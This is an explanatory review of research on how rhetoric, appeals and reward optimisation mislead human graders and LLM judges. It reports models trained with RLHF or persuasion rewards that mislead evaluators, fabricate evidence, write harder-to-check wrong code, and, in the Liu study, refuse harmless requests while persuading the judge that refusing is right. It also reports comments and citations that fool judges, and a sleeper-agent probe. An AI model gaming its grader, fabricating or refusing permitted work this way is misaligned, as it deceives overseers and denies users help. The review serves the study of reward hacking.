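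The advantage of true arguments over false ones depended heavily on people's initial confidence. In the fitted model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their answer and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were initially right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that a false argument would persuade them fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were initially wrong, the chance that a true argument would persuade them fell only from 83% to 77%.

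A developer could not simply rely on confident graders, however. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those were wrong. The experiment used questions that people tend to get wrong, so confidence may be a better guide on other questions. But people mostly need help with questions they are unsure about, where Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage.

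People responded to the quality of arguments to some extent. In the first four rounds of experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with a bare hint adopted its answer 25% of the time when it was true and 32% of the time when it was false. When the assistant explained its answer in conversation, they adopted it 81% of the time when it was true and 48% when it was false. Conversation made wrong answers more convincing, but it helped correct answers much more. The assistant's track record always matched its current answer in these rounds, but track records had no measurable effect on participants without feedback.

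It is less clear that truth itself caused the advantage. Models may argue better for answers they would give without being told what to argue, and those answers are usually correct. Models also gave up defending a falsehood in 12 conversations. Without those conversations, the pooled advantage fell just short of statistical significance, although the effect of confidence remained. In experiment 4, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference just short of significance. The truth advantage may therefore be smaller for more skilled persuaders, but the experiment did not show that the human and GPT-5 advantages differed.

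Participants' disposition to engage in effortful thinking, called need for cognition, predicted their resistance to persuasion better than their self-reported expertise did. In the first three experiments, persuaders succeeded about 3.9 percentage points less often with participants who scored one standard deviation higher on this trait. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate initial answers but were no harder to persuade. Both results fit the elaboration likelihood model if knowledge protects people only when they use it.

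### Persuading with more claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. In each conversation, a model tried to move the participant towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group. They used a language model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

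Providing facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Conversations with more checkable claims were generally more persuasive, but the claims were often less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

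Hackenburg and colleagues also ran a version of best-of-n that selected for persuasiveness. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, generated at least 12 replies at each turn, and used the one with the highest score. With open Llama models, this increased the effect on opinions by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but it came from selecting for persuasion, without any instruction to use false information.

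In the combinations of model, instructions and training that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all combinations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 on average.

The falsehoods were probably not what persuaded people. Telling a Llama model to fabricate information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points without making it significantly more persuasive. That increase is too small for a strong test, but in the wider data the researchers also found no evidence that more inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive, once they accounted for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims. A reward based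 on persuasion would still encourage inaccuracy, because extra claims persuade readers, who do not reliably penalise the false ones.

These participants were members of the public giving political opinions, which have no answer key. The results therefore cover the accuracy of the supporting claims but not of the conclusions. The models were also told to persuade, unlike a model that is simply answering a labeller's question.

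### What makes people harder to mislead

Careful checking helps graders catch errors. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in the assertive answers about eleven times as often as their crowd workers did. They suggest selecting annotators, training them and giving them incentives to be accurate, but they did not test which of these would matter most. The older persuasion experiments support giving people more time and a personal reason to care, at least where people can recognise weak arguments as weak.

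Extra time may not help graders much if they have no reason to use it. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants had up to five minutes for each conversation but used 1.2 on average. The researchers did not pay them for correct answers and list this as a limitation. Labellers who earn more by working faster have even less reason to check. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators misled by an RLHF-trained model also had a time limit, so their error rates may not hold for graders with more time.

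Feedback made the largest measured difference, reducing the success of a consistently wrong assistant from 48% to 21% in experiment 3. A developer could give labellers similar feedback by mixing in questions with known answers and showing them their mistakes. But feedback also seemed to reduce reliance on one-line hints from an unhelpful source, from 16% to 6%. Those hints contained no arguments to evaluate, so participants may mainly have learned which source to distrust. That would not help a labeller who compares two anonymous answers and has to find the mistake in the text.

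## How rhetoric changes the scores given by LLM judges

LLM judges can grade thousands of answers without time pressure or fatigue, and they are much easier to experiment on than people. A person who has graded an answer will remember it when grading a reworded version, but an LLM can grade the two versions in separate sessions. Researchers can therefore measure quite precisely how rhetoric alone changes an LLM judge's scores.

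### The minimal-pair method

A minimal pair is two texts with the same content but different rhetoric, like the style-only pairs used to test reward models. Researchers have the judge score both versions and average the difference over many answers. In the scoring model from earlier sections, this average estimates b for one kind of polish.

This estimate does not measure how much harm the polish does. A shift of a tenth of a point hardly matters if correct answers score two points higher than wrong ones, but it can decide the outcome when two answers are nearly tied. The harm also depends on whether wrong answers are more polished than correct ones.

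Testing a judge by rewriting an answer in a different tone can go wrong in two ways. The rewrite may also change the content, for instance by dropping a caveat, or the score may change just because the wording is different. A careful experiment therefore includes opposite rewrites, such as a more assertive version and a more cautious one. If both raise the score, greater assertiveness does not explain the increase.

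### Appeals added to wrong maths solutions

Persuasive language doesn't change whether a maths solution is right. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to questions from six maths benchmarks. They then added one of seven kinds of appeal to each solution, and 14 LLM judges scored the results from 0 to 5. The appeals used flattery or pity, or cited the judge's supposed past verdicts (consistency), majority opinion, an expert's approval, the judge's identity as a logical evaluator or the author's effort (reciprocity).

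Appeals to consistency had the largest effect. In the detailed results for four judges on six benchmarks, they raised the average score in 22 of 24 cases. The largest rise was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5 Turbo graded competition problems.

Hwang and colleagues report that appeals to consistency raise scores by 3.55% on average, but their averages leave out the cases in which the score did not rise. Across all 24 cases, the average rise for consistency is still 3.2%, while the reported 1.41% rise for appeals to majority opinion becomes a 0.7% fall. GPT-4o, the most robust judge they tested, gave lower scores in 28 of its 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark.

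These shifts are small compared with the scores wrong solutions earned without any appeal. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them about 4 out of 5 on average, and the open model Qwen 2.5 14B gave them between 3.0 and 3.7. Some of this may be fair partial credit for correct steps, but a developer who used these scores as a reward would reward many wrong solutions even without the appeals.

Small shifts have more effect when a judge compares two answers. In a test with 100 questions, Qwen 2.5 14B preferred solution A 36% of the time and solution B 41% of the time, and called the rest ties. Adding an appeal to consistency to A raised its share to 42%, mostly by turning ties into preferences for A, while B's share stayed at about 41%.

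Hwang and colleagues also tested two prompt changes with the same judge on one benchmark. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion weakened the effect of some appeals, including those to consistency, but not those to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the judge often used the persuasive language in its own justification.

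### Comments and names in code

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on 2,000 programs that people had submitted to coding contests, half of them correct. The judges saw only the task and the code, and decided whether the code was correct. The researchers changed variable names, added comments or inserted unused functions, none of which affects what a program does.

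Adding the comment "correct code" increased the judges' approval more than any other change. The table shows how often four judges accepted Python programs with and without the comment.

| Judge | Correct programs, no comment | Correct programs, with comment | Wrong programs, no comment | Wrong programs, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 92.2% | 36.9% | 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 88.1% | 36.5% | 48.2% |
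| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% | 82.8% | 19.3% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% | 83.3% | 16.5% | 41.9% |

The comment raised approval of both correct and wrong programs, as one would expect of polish. Not every judge became less accurate overall. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, because it had been rejecting half of the correct programs and the comment made it more lenient. The danger is greater when only some programs carry the comment. Llama accepted 41.9% of wrong programs with the comment, close to the 49.0% of correct programs it accepted without it.

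Other comments made judges too strict. When comments misdescribed the task, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%.

Some of the changes would probably not impress a human reader. Replacing variable names with strings of 24 random letters makes code harder to follow, yet it raised Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs from 36.5% to 48.2%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding eight raised Gemini's rate to 53%. A developer who looks only for polish that sways people could miss these effects.

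Moon and colleagues then had Gemini write test cases before giving its verdict, again on Python programs. This reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs from 11.7 percentage points to 6.7, and the effect of random names from 11.7 to 7.4. But the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, mainly because it rejected more correct ones. Running a program against a reliable test suite avoids the problem, since comments and names do not change its output.

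### Framing in scientific papers

Scientific papers leave much more room for emphasis than maths solutions or short programs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, studied 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper along six dimensions of rhetoric, once in each direction. Together with the originals and further rewrites that combined all six dimensions, this made 4,200 manuscripts. Five models then reviewed the manuscripts and gave them scores of up to 10.

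The table shows the average change from the original paper's score, across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two review prompts.

| Dimension | First version | Change | Opposite version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | More emphasis on reported comparisons | +0.29 | Less emphasis | −0.30 |
| Novelty | More assertive claims | +0.19 | More cautious claims | −0.35 |
| Scope | Broader framing | +0.14 | Narrower framing | −0.29 |
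| Contributions | Explicitly signposted | +0.19 | Woven into the text | +0.05 |
| Technical language | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More complex | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 |

For each of the first three dimensions, the two versions clearly moved the score in opposite directions. For technical language, both versions raised the score, so part of the gain came from rewriting itself. Testing only the formal version would have made the whole gain look like an effect of formality.

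The effects on acceptance were larger than these fractions of a point suggest. The share of papers scoring 6 or more, which counts as at least a weak recommendation to accept, differed between the two versions by 13 percentage points for evidence, 12 for novelty and 9 for scope.

Cautious claims about novelty lowered the reviewers' scores more than assertive claims raised them. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for dropping hedges, including those that reflect real uncertainty.

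Novelty and evidence framing also changed the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation. A presentation score therefore does not isolate the influence of presentation.

One review prompt, a strict one, required concrete evidence for high ratings and instructed the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. It lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not consistently reduce the effects of rewriting. The score gap between the two versions for evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points, perhaps because a reviewer looking for evidence gives more weight to a paper that stresses it. Li and colleagues found that the change varied among reviewers.

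The content was less tightly controlled here than in the maths and code experiments. The rewriting models were told to preserve methods, values and findings, but they could reword whole papers, including tables and captions. Pointing out a comparison that a reader might miss can also be a real improvement to a paper. Most results also rest on one review per manuscript, so chance affects the scores. Very low initial scores tended to rise after any rewrite and very high ones tended to fall, as one would expect if some of them were partly due to chance.

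### Judges that cannot score rhetoric alone

A developer could try to remove the influence of rhetoric by having a judge score it separately and then correcting for that score. This requires a judge that can assess how well someone argues for a conclusion the judge believes is false.

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had fifteen models rate the persuasiveness of the arguments in ConvinceQA on a scale from 1 to 7. The dataset contains 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, which cover misinformation, harmful statements and matters of opinion.

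Some of the items were assertions with no argument. For example, one model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1. It gave the same sentence with "cannot" in place of "can" a score of 6, and labeled the second sentence as relying on evidence. Human raters gave both sentences a 1. Across the harmful claims and misinformation, the average gap between a claim and its negation reached 3.4 points for some models. The gap remained under all four prompts, including one that instructed the judge to rate rhetoric regardless of agreement.

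In 88% of the failures that Zahraei and colleagues analysed, the LLM judge's reasoning mentioned that an assertion lacked evidence, but the judge still gave a high score, often on the grounds that the assertion was generally accepted.

The human ratings are evidence against the objection that true statements really are more persuasive and the judges were only predicting how readers would react. So is an experiment with an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. The researchers trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents that praised him. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points. Because there are no facts about Anvik, the model's scores could only have followed its training.

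Preference training widened the gap on misinformation in Tulu-3, the only model tested at successive stages of training. The gap was 2.44 points after the model learned to imitate example answers. It rose to 3.29 after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, and was still 3.14 after training with verifiable rewards.

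The same bias appeared when models graded essays and debates. Gemma-2-9B scored well-written essays 3.4 points lower when they argued for a harmful claim, while Llama-3.1-8B scored them only 0.24 points lower. In debates where both sides used the same speech structure, the side arguing for the truth scored between 0.4 and 2.2 points higher. Asking for explicit reasoning increased one model's gap on harmful claims from 0.36 to 2.86 points.

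Relying on prior beliefs is not necessarily a fault in a judge assessing correctness. A developer wants the judge to know that bleach does not cure COVID-19, and accurate beliefs like this give correct answers an advantage. But if the judge holds a false belief, a good argument for the truth may not change its score.

The results are more damaging to the plan of scoring rhetoric separately. If a judge gives higher rhetoric scores to answers it believes, correcting for those scores would take away some of the credit for being right. Asking about accuracy directly seems safer. Scoring accuracy separately helped LLM judges in Wu and Aji's experiment, though the strict review prompt shows that instructions to focus on substance have limits.

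Requiring judges to give evidence before stating a preference may also help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Kumar, 2026) tested LLM judges on summaries with irrelevant labels attached and found that they fitted both their verdicts and their explanations to the labels. The judges became much less sensitive to the labels when they had to give evidence first.

### Changing a verdict after a rebuttal

Someone can also try to persuade a judge after it has given its verdict. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) calls a judge's tendency to change its decision in later conversation "post-decision manipulability".

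*Challenging the Evaluator* measured this tendency in eight models on multiple-choice questions. Each model gave an answer and its reasoning, then saw a rebuttal with a different answer from another model. The first answer was correct in about half of the cases, and the rebuttal was correct in the rest. The researchers varied how much of the other model's reasoning the rebuttal included and counted how often the first model switched to the rebuttal's answer.

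| Content of the rebuttal | Switched from a correct answer to a wrong one | Switched from a wrong answer to the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| About half of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| All of the reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |

Full reasoning made wrong rebuttals succeed 29 percentage points more often and correct rebuttals 35 points more often, so most of its persuasive effect did not depend on whether the conclusion was right. The advantage of correct rebuttals over wrong ones grew only from 15 points to 21.

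The averages hide large differences between models. With full reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini abandoned 21% of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 80%.

The quality of the reasoning had some influence on which rebuttals succeeded. In a sample of 319 exchanges, another model rated successful rebuttals slightly better than the answers they replaced, and unsuccessful ones clearly worse. But that model was also an LLM judge, so its ratings may partly reflect persuasiveness.

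A good judge often changes its verdict when a rebuttal is correct and rarely does when the rebuttal is wrong. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which examines models as legal decision tools, describes the difficulty as staying open to compelling arguments without becoming overly impressionable.

By that measure, models did better when they saw both answers at once and had to choose the more accurate one. They gave up correct answers 31% of the time, compared with 45% in conversation, and wrong answers 56% of the time, compared with 66%. GPT-4o mini was an exception and switched more often in the side-by-side test. These results are mildly encouraging for preference training, where judges usually compare answers side by side, but less so for judges that read a critic's reply after forming a view.

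*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that the reasoning given with an answer can also persuade a judge that should be verifying it. A judge that cannot tell whether an answer is correct may not be able to assess the reasoning behind it either. Rejecting every answer with flawed reasoning would not solve this, because some of those answers are correct.

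### Reasoning models from 2026

Most of the judges in the maths, code and rebuttal experiments date from 2024 or 2025. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested newer judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6, which can both reason at length before answering. The results vary greatly with the kind of rhetoric.

A bare claim that an answer is correct now rarely misleads some LLM judges. Subramanian took 300 pairs of answers, added a false note to the worse answer saying that someone had verified it, and told all the judges to ignore claims about grading. Of the verdicts that were correct without the note, it reversed 0.4% for Opus 5.5 and 1.1% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The accuracy of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 75% to 88%, which suggests that it counted the note against the answer. But the note reversed 77% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model.

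Extended reasoning does not seem to be the main cause of this resistance, since GPT-5.6 without reasoning changed only 2.3% of its correct verdicts. But reasoning did raise GPT-5.6's accuracy from 84% to 93% on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 changed 10% of its verdicts there when the two answers swapped places, while the judges that reasoned changed at most 3%.

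In Subramanian's tests, fake citations still changed about 30% of verdicts for every conversational model, including Opus 5.5 with reasoning. The tests used material from *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), which catalogued biases in LLM judges, including deference to authoritative references. The results for invented quotations are unreliable, because two models that checked the rewrites found that most of those with invented quotations had also changed the content. Most rewrites with other types of fake citation passed the check.

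Emotional tone changed even more verdicts. When the better answer had an angry, fearful or sad tone, between 58% and 91% of the conversational models' verdicts changed, depending on the model and the emotion. A judge of overall quality could reasonably prefer a calm answer to an angry one, so part of this may be good judgment. But if the verdict is meant to reflect correctness, tone is a confound.

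These judges also caught most faulty arguments. When Subramanian used versions of the better answer with a logical fallacy inserted, Opus 5.5 correctly changed its verdict 93% of the time. A judge can detect a fallacy from the text alone, but it may be unable to tell a fake citation from a real one if it cannot look it up.

An LLM judge can reach the wrong verdict even when it has access to the evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two LLM judges that could inspect a database after another model had moved 200 rows into it. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, which should have settled the question. But the judge that had also seen a false assessment attributed to an expert failed the work, while the other passed it with a score of 0.99. This single example does not show how often such errors happen.

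## What happens when a model is trained against a single grader

A grader that accepts some wrong answers does damage only if training leads the model to produce more of those answers. Wen and colleagues, whose model invented the statistics about open-access journals, ran the first systematic test of whether this happens with human evaluators.

### A test with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had set the answer key. In APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the unit tests (34 on average).

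The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They trained both with PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF. For the questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one predicted how people had judged arguments about such passages. The general one predicted user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models.

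There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the reward came from a crude rule. A program scored 1 if it passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. The rule was based on a pilot in which evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. Its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

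Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the answers to questions, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They earned more money for correct verdicts, unlike participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues on consistently wrong advice.

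| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. The evaluators in the first row ended up doing worse than that.

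Carelessness does not explain the increase in evaluators' errors. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before RLHF). Most evaluators also made more errors on the trained model's answers (71% to 90%, depending on the task and reward).

Training had changed the answers themselves. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The original sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the answer it had picked. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer helper functions, and that contained fewer of the obvious errors evaluators looked for first. In one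 example, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and the trained model's program passed 26.8%. The evaluator easily found the error in the original model's program but accepted the trained model's program because it passed every test the evaluator had written.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward. The models became more accurate, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than before. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, since the training algorithm was the same.

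They also tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, on a scale where 50% is chance, when tested on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. On the RLHF-trained model, the best probe did little better than chance. This may be because the model did not represent its wrong programs as wrong, so there was no internal sign of misbehaviour to find.

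### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a serious problem in the QuALITY experiment. During reinforcement learning, the policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of these shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they could not check which answer was right.

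Chandna and colleagues first reran the training with the general reward model and, as in the original result, the reward rose while accuracy slipped. The trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

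Wen and colleagues defended the missing text as part of the design. They argued that a busy person cannot check a long article either, so a reward model with limited information is a realistic stand-in. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this choice and presents its set-up as standard. They still consider the underlying risk plausible, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

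The objection seriously weakens the QuALITY result as evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally let the policy read the text it has to answer questions about. It does not change the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers even though they had the whole passage. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so we do not know whether the remaining errors in their improved model had also become more convincing. Their new prompts told both models that quotations would be checked against the passage, which may have discouraged them from inventing quotations.

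The programming result is less open to question. The training code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. Its 384-token limit on programs may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training.

The QuALITY experiment is best read as showing what a policy learns when it cannot find the answer and the reward model cannot check it. The scoring model predicts the same outcome.

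### Rewarding a change of belief

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a model explicitly to persuade. Their game uses records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Over three turns, it argues for conviction to a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The larger model plays a juror and reports how likely it is to convict. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Any evidence not on the list counts as fabricated, which makes fabrication much easier to measure than in an open-ended conversation.

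A "stubborn" juror starts with a conviction probability of 0.1, so a prosecutor can raise it by at most 0.9. After 100 training steps, both prosecutor models raised it by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Training with a stubborn juror also led to fabrication in more games than training with a neutral juror that started at 0.5 (nearly all games, compared with 73%). The models also fabricated more on tasks outside the training, where they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet.

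Wei and colleagues labelled the strategies used in 8,800 games to find out which ones the reward favoured. After adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between prompts and models, they found that false information, misrepresentation of real evidence and pressure on the juror to change its belief were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief. Logical appeals were also associated with success. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was honest, so the policy could adopt whichever successful strategies were easiest to find.

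These are correlations, and one argument can use several strategies at once. Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra claims persuaded people whether or not the claims were accurate. Something similar may have happened here, since invented evidence also makes a case look longer and stronger. Because the prosecutor always argues for conviction, the results concern how honest the argument was, not whether the juror reached the right verdict.

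### Lying or failing to notice

A model that fabricates evidence may know that the claim is unsupported, or it may mistake the claim for something on the list. Wei and colleagues tested this by collecting 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training and asking the models whether each claim was true. In one version, the model saw the case and the evidence and answered the question. In the other, the judge interrupted the model's argument as prosecutor and required a truthful answer.

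Models from later in training accepted more of the fabrications as true, even though the claims that later models invented were easier to recognise as false. Training apparently made the models worse at telling real evidence from invented evidence. They also made more mistakes when asked mid-trial, as prosecutors, than when asked directly. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrications are hallucinations, meaning errors the model does not recognise. The mid-trial answers are weaker evidence for this, because a model playing a prosecutor might keep defending a claim that it would reject elsewhere.

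Teaching a model to spot false claims may not reduce fabrication. When Wei and colleagues added such training, the models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications but used about as many dishonest or coercive strategies as before, because the reward still favoured fabrication.

Instructions had only a temporary effect. Before reinforcement learning, a prompt that defined acceptable and unacceptable strategies reduced the use of unacceptable ones by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Training on examples of honest persuasion reduced it further, by up to 45%. Once the models were rewarded for changing the juror's belief, they quickly returned to the prohibited strategies. Sometimes they listed these strategies as forbidden in their reasoning and then used them in their arguments.

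Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of unacceptable strategy that an LLM judge found in a game. The table shows the changes over 200 steps of training with this penalty. The second row is for a model that was first trained on honest examples written by GPT-5.4-mini.

| Starting point | Unacceptable strategies, 4B | Unacceptable strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
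|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Instructions and honest examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The penalty made the models more honest but limited their gains in persuasiveness. Without it, training had raised the belief shift by about 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B. The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion, the category that includes fabricated evidence.

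Another reason for caution is that the same Qwen model played the juror, supplied the penalties and counted the unacceptable strategies afterwards. If the prosecutor learned to fabricate in ways this model missed, the count would fall without the prosecutor becoming more honest. An auditor that took no part in the training would give a better test.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A developer with a weak grader might replace it with a judge that reasons for longer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a set-up like the one Gao and colleagues used for reward models. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, was the gold standard, scoring answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores, trained policies against those judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

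Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training, while their gold-standard scores rose for a time and then dropped. Larger judges only delayed the drop, and neither a KL penalty nor rubrics from the gold-standard judge prevented it.

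With judges that reasoned, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when the researchers inspected 100 outputs from the most successful policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it consistently refused harmless requests and added text meant to convince the judge that refusing was the right response.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in the experiment. The policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. This placed the 8-billion-parameter model above Gemini 2.5. gpt-oss-120b still gave high scores when its instructions were rewritten to warn against this specific behaviour. The two policies trained from Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so not every policy finds an exploit this general.

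A person would notice the problem after reading a few of these outputs, whereas the wrong programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues looked plausible. But a developer who used LLM judges for both training and evaluation might never have a person read the outputs.

The reasoning judges may have led the policy to this exploit because, before their own reinforcement learning, they had learned to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step for the 4B judge, its agreement with the gold standard hardly changed (85.1, down from 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but policies trained against it scored poorly with the gold standard. Perhaps the judges that imitated the larger model's reasoning also picked up its blind spots, so the same text fooled both. The experiment does not prove this, but it does show that agreement on a fixed set of answers is a poor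 guide to what a judge will reward in training. A 14B judge without reasoning had slightly higher agreement (87.8), and policies still hacked it in the ordinary way.

### How far a policy can fool its judge

There are two common explanations for how quickly a policy learns to fool a judge. The speed may depend on the capability gap, so that a judge takes longer to fool the more capable it is than the policy, or it may depend mainly on the judge itself. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 policies against several judges on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and solution but no answer key, and had to say immediately whether the final answer was correct.

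The results for the 0.5B policy, which started at 33% accuracy, show how much the judge matters. Acceptance and accuracy are both measured on new problems.

| Judge | Answers accepted at the start | Answers accepted after 150 steps | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
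| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |

Across all 12 pairings of policy and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. Training with the answer key as the reward raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The 0.5B policy did not clearly improve even with the answer key, but its accuracy did not collapse as it did with the weakest judges.

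Most of the accepted wrong solutions were fluent and contained an ordinary mistake. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

Wang measured how badly a judge was fooled as the share of its possible extra mistakes that it came to make:

(false positive rate − starting false positive rate) / (1 − starting false positive rate)

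For example, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at the start and 86% late in training, which gives a value of about 0.81. Judges that were better at separating correct from wrong answers before training were fooled less by the end, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Within each model family the larger judge did better, but size did not predict how well judges did across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final values were 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

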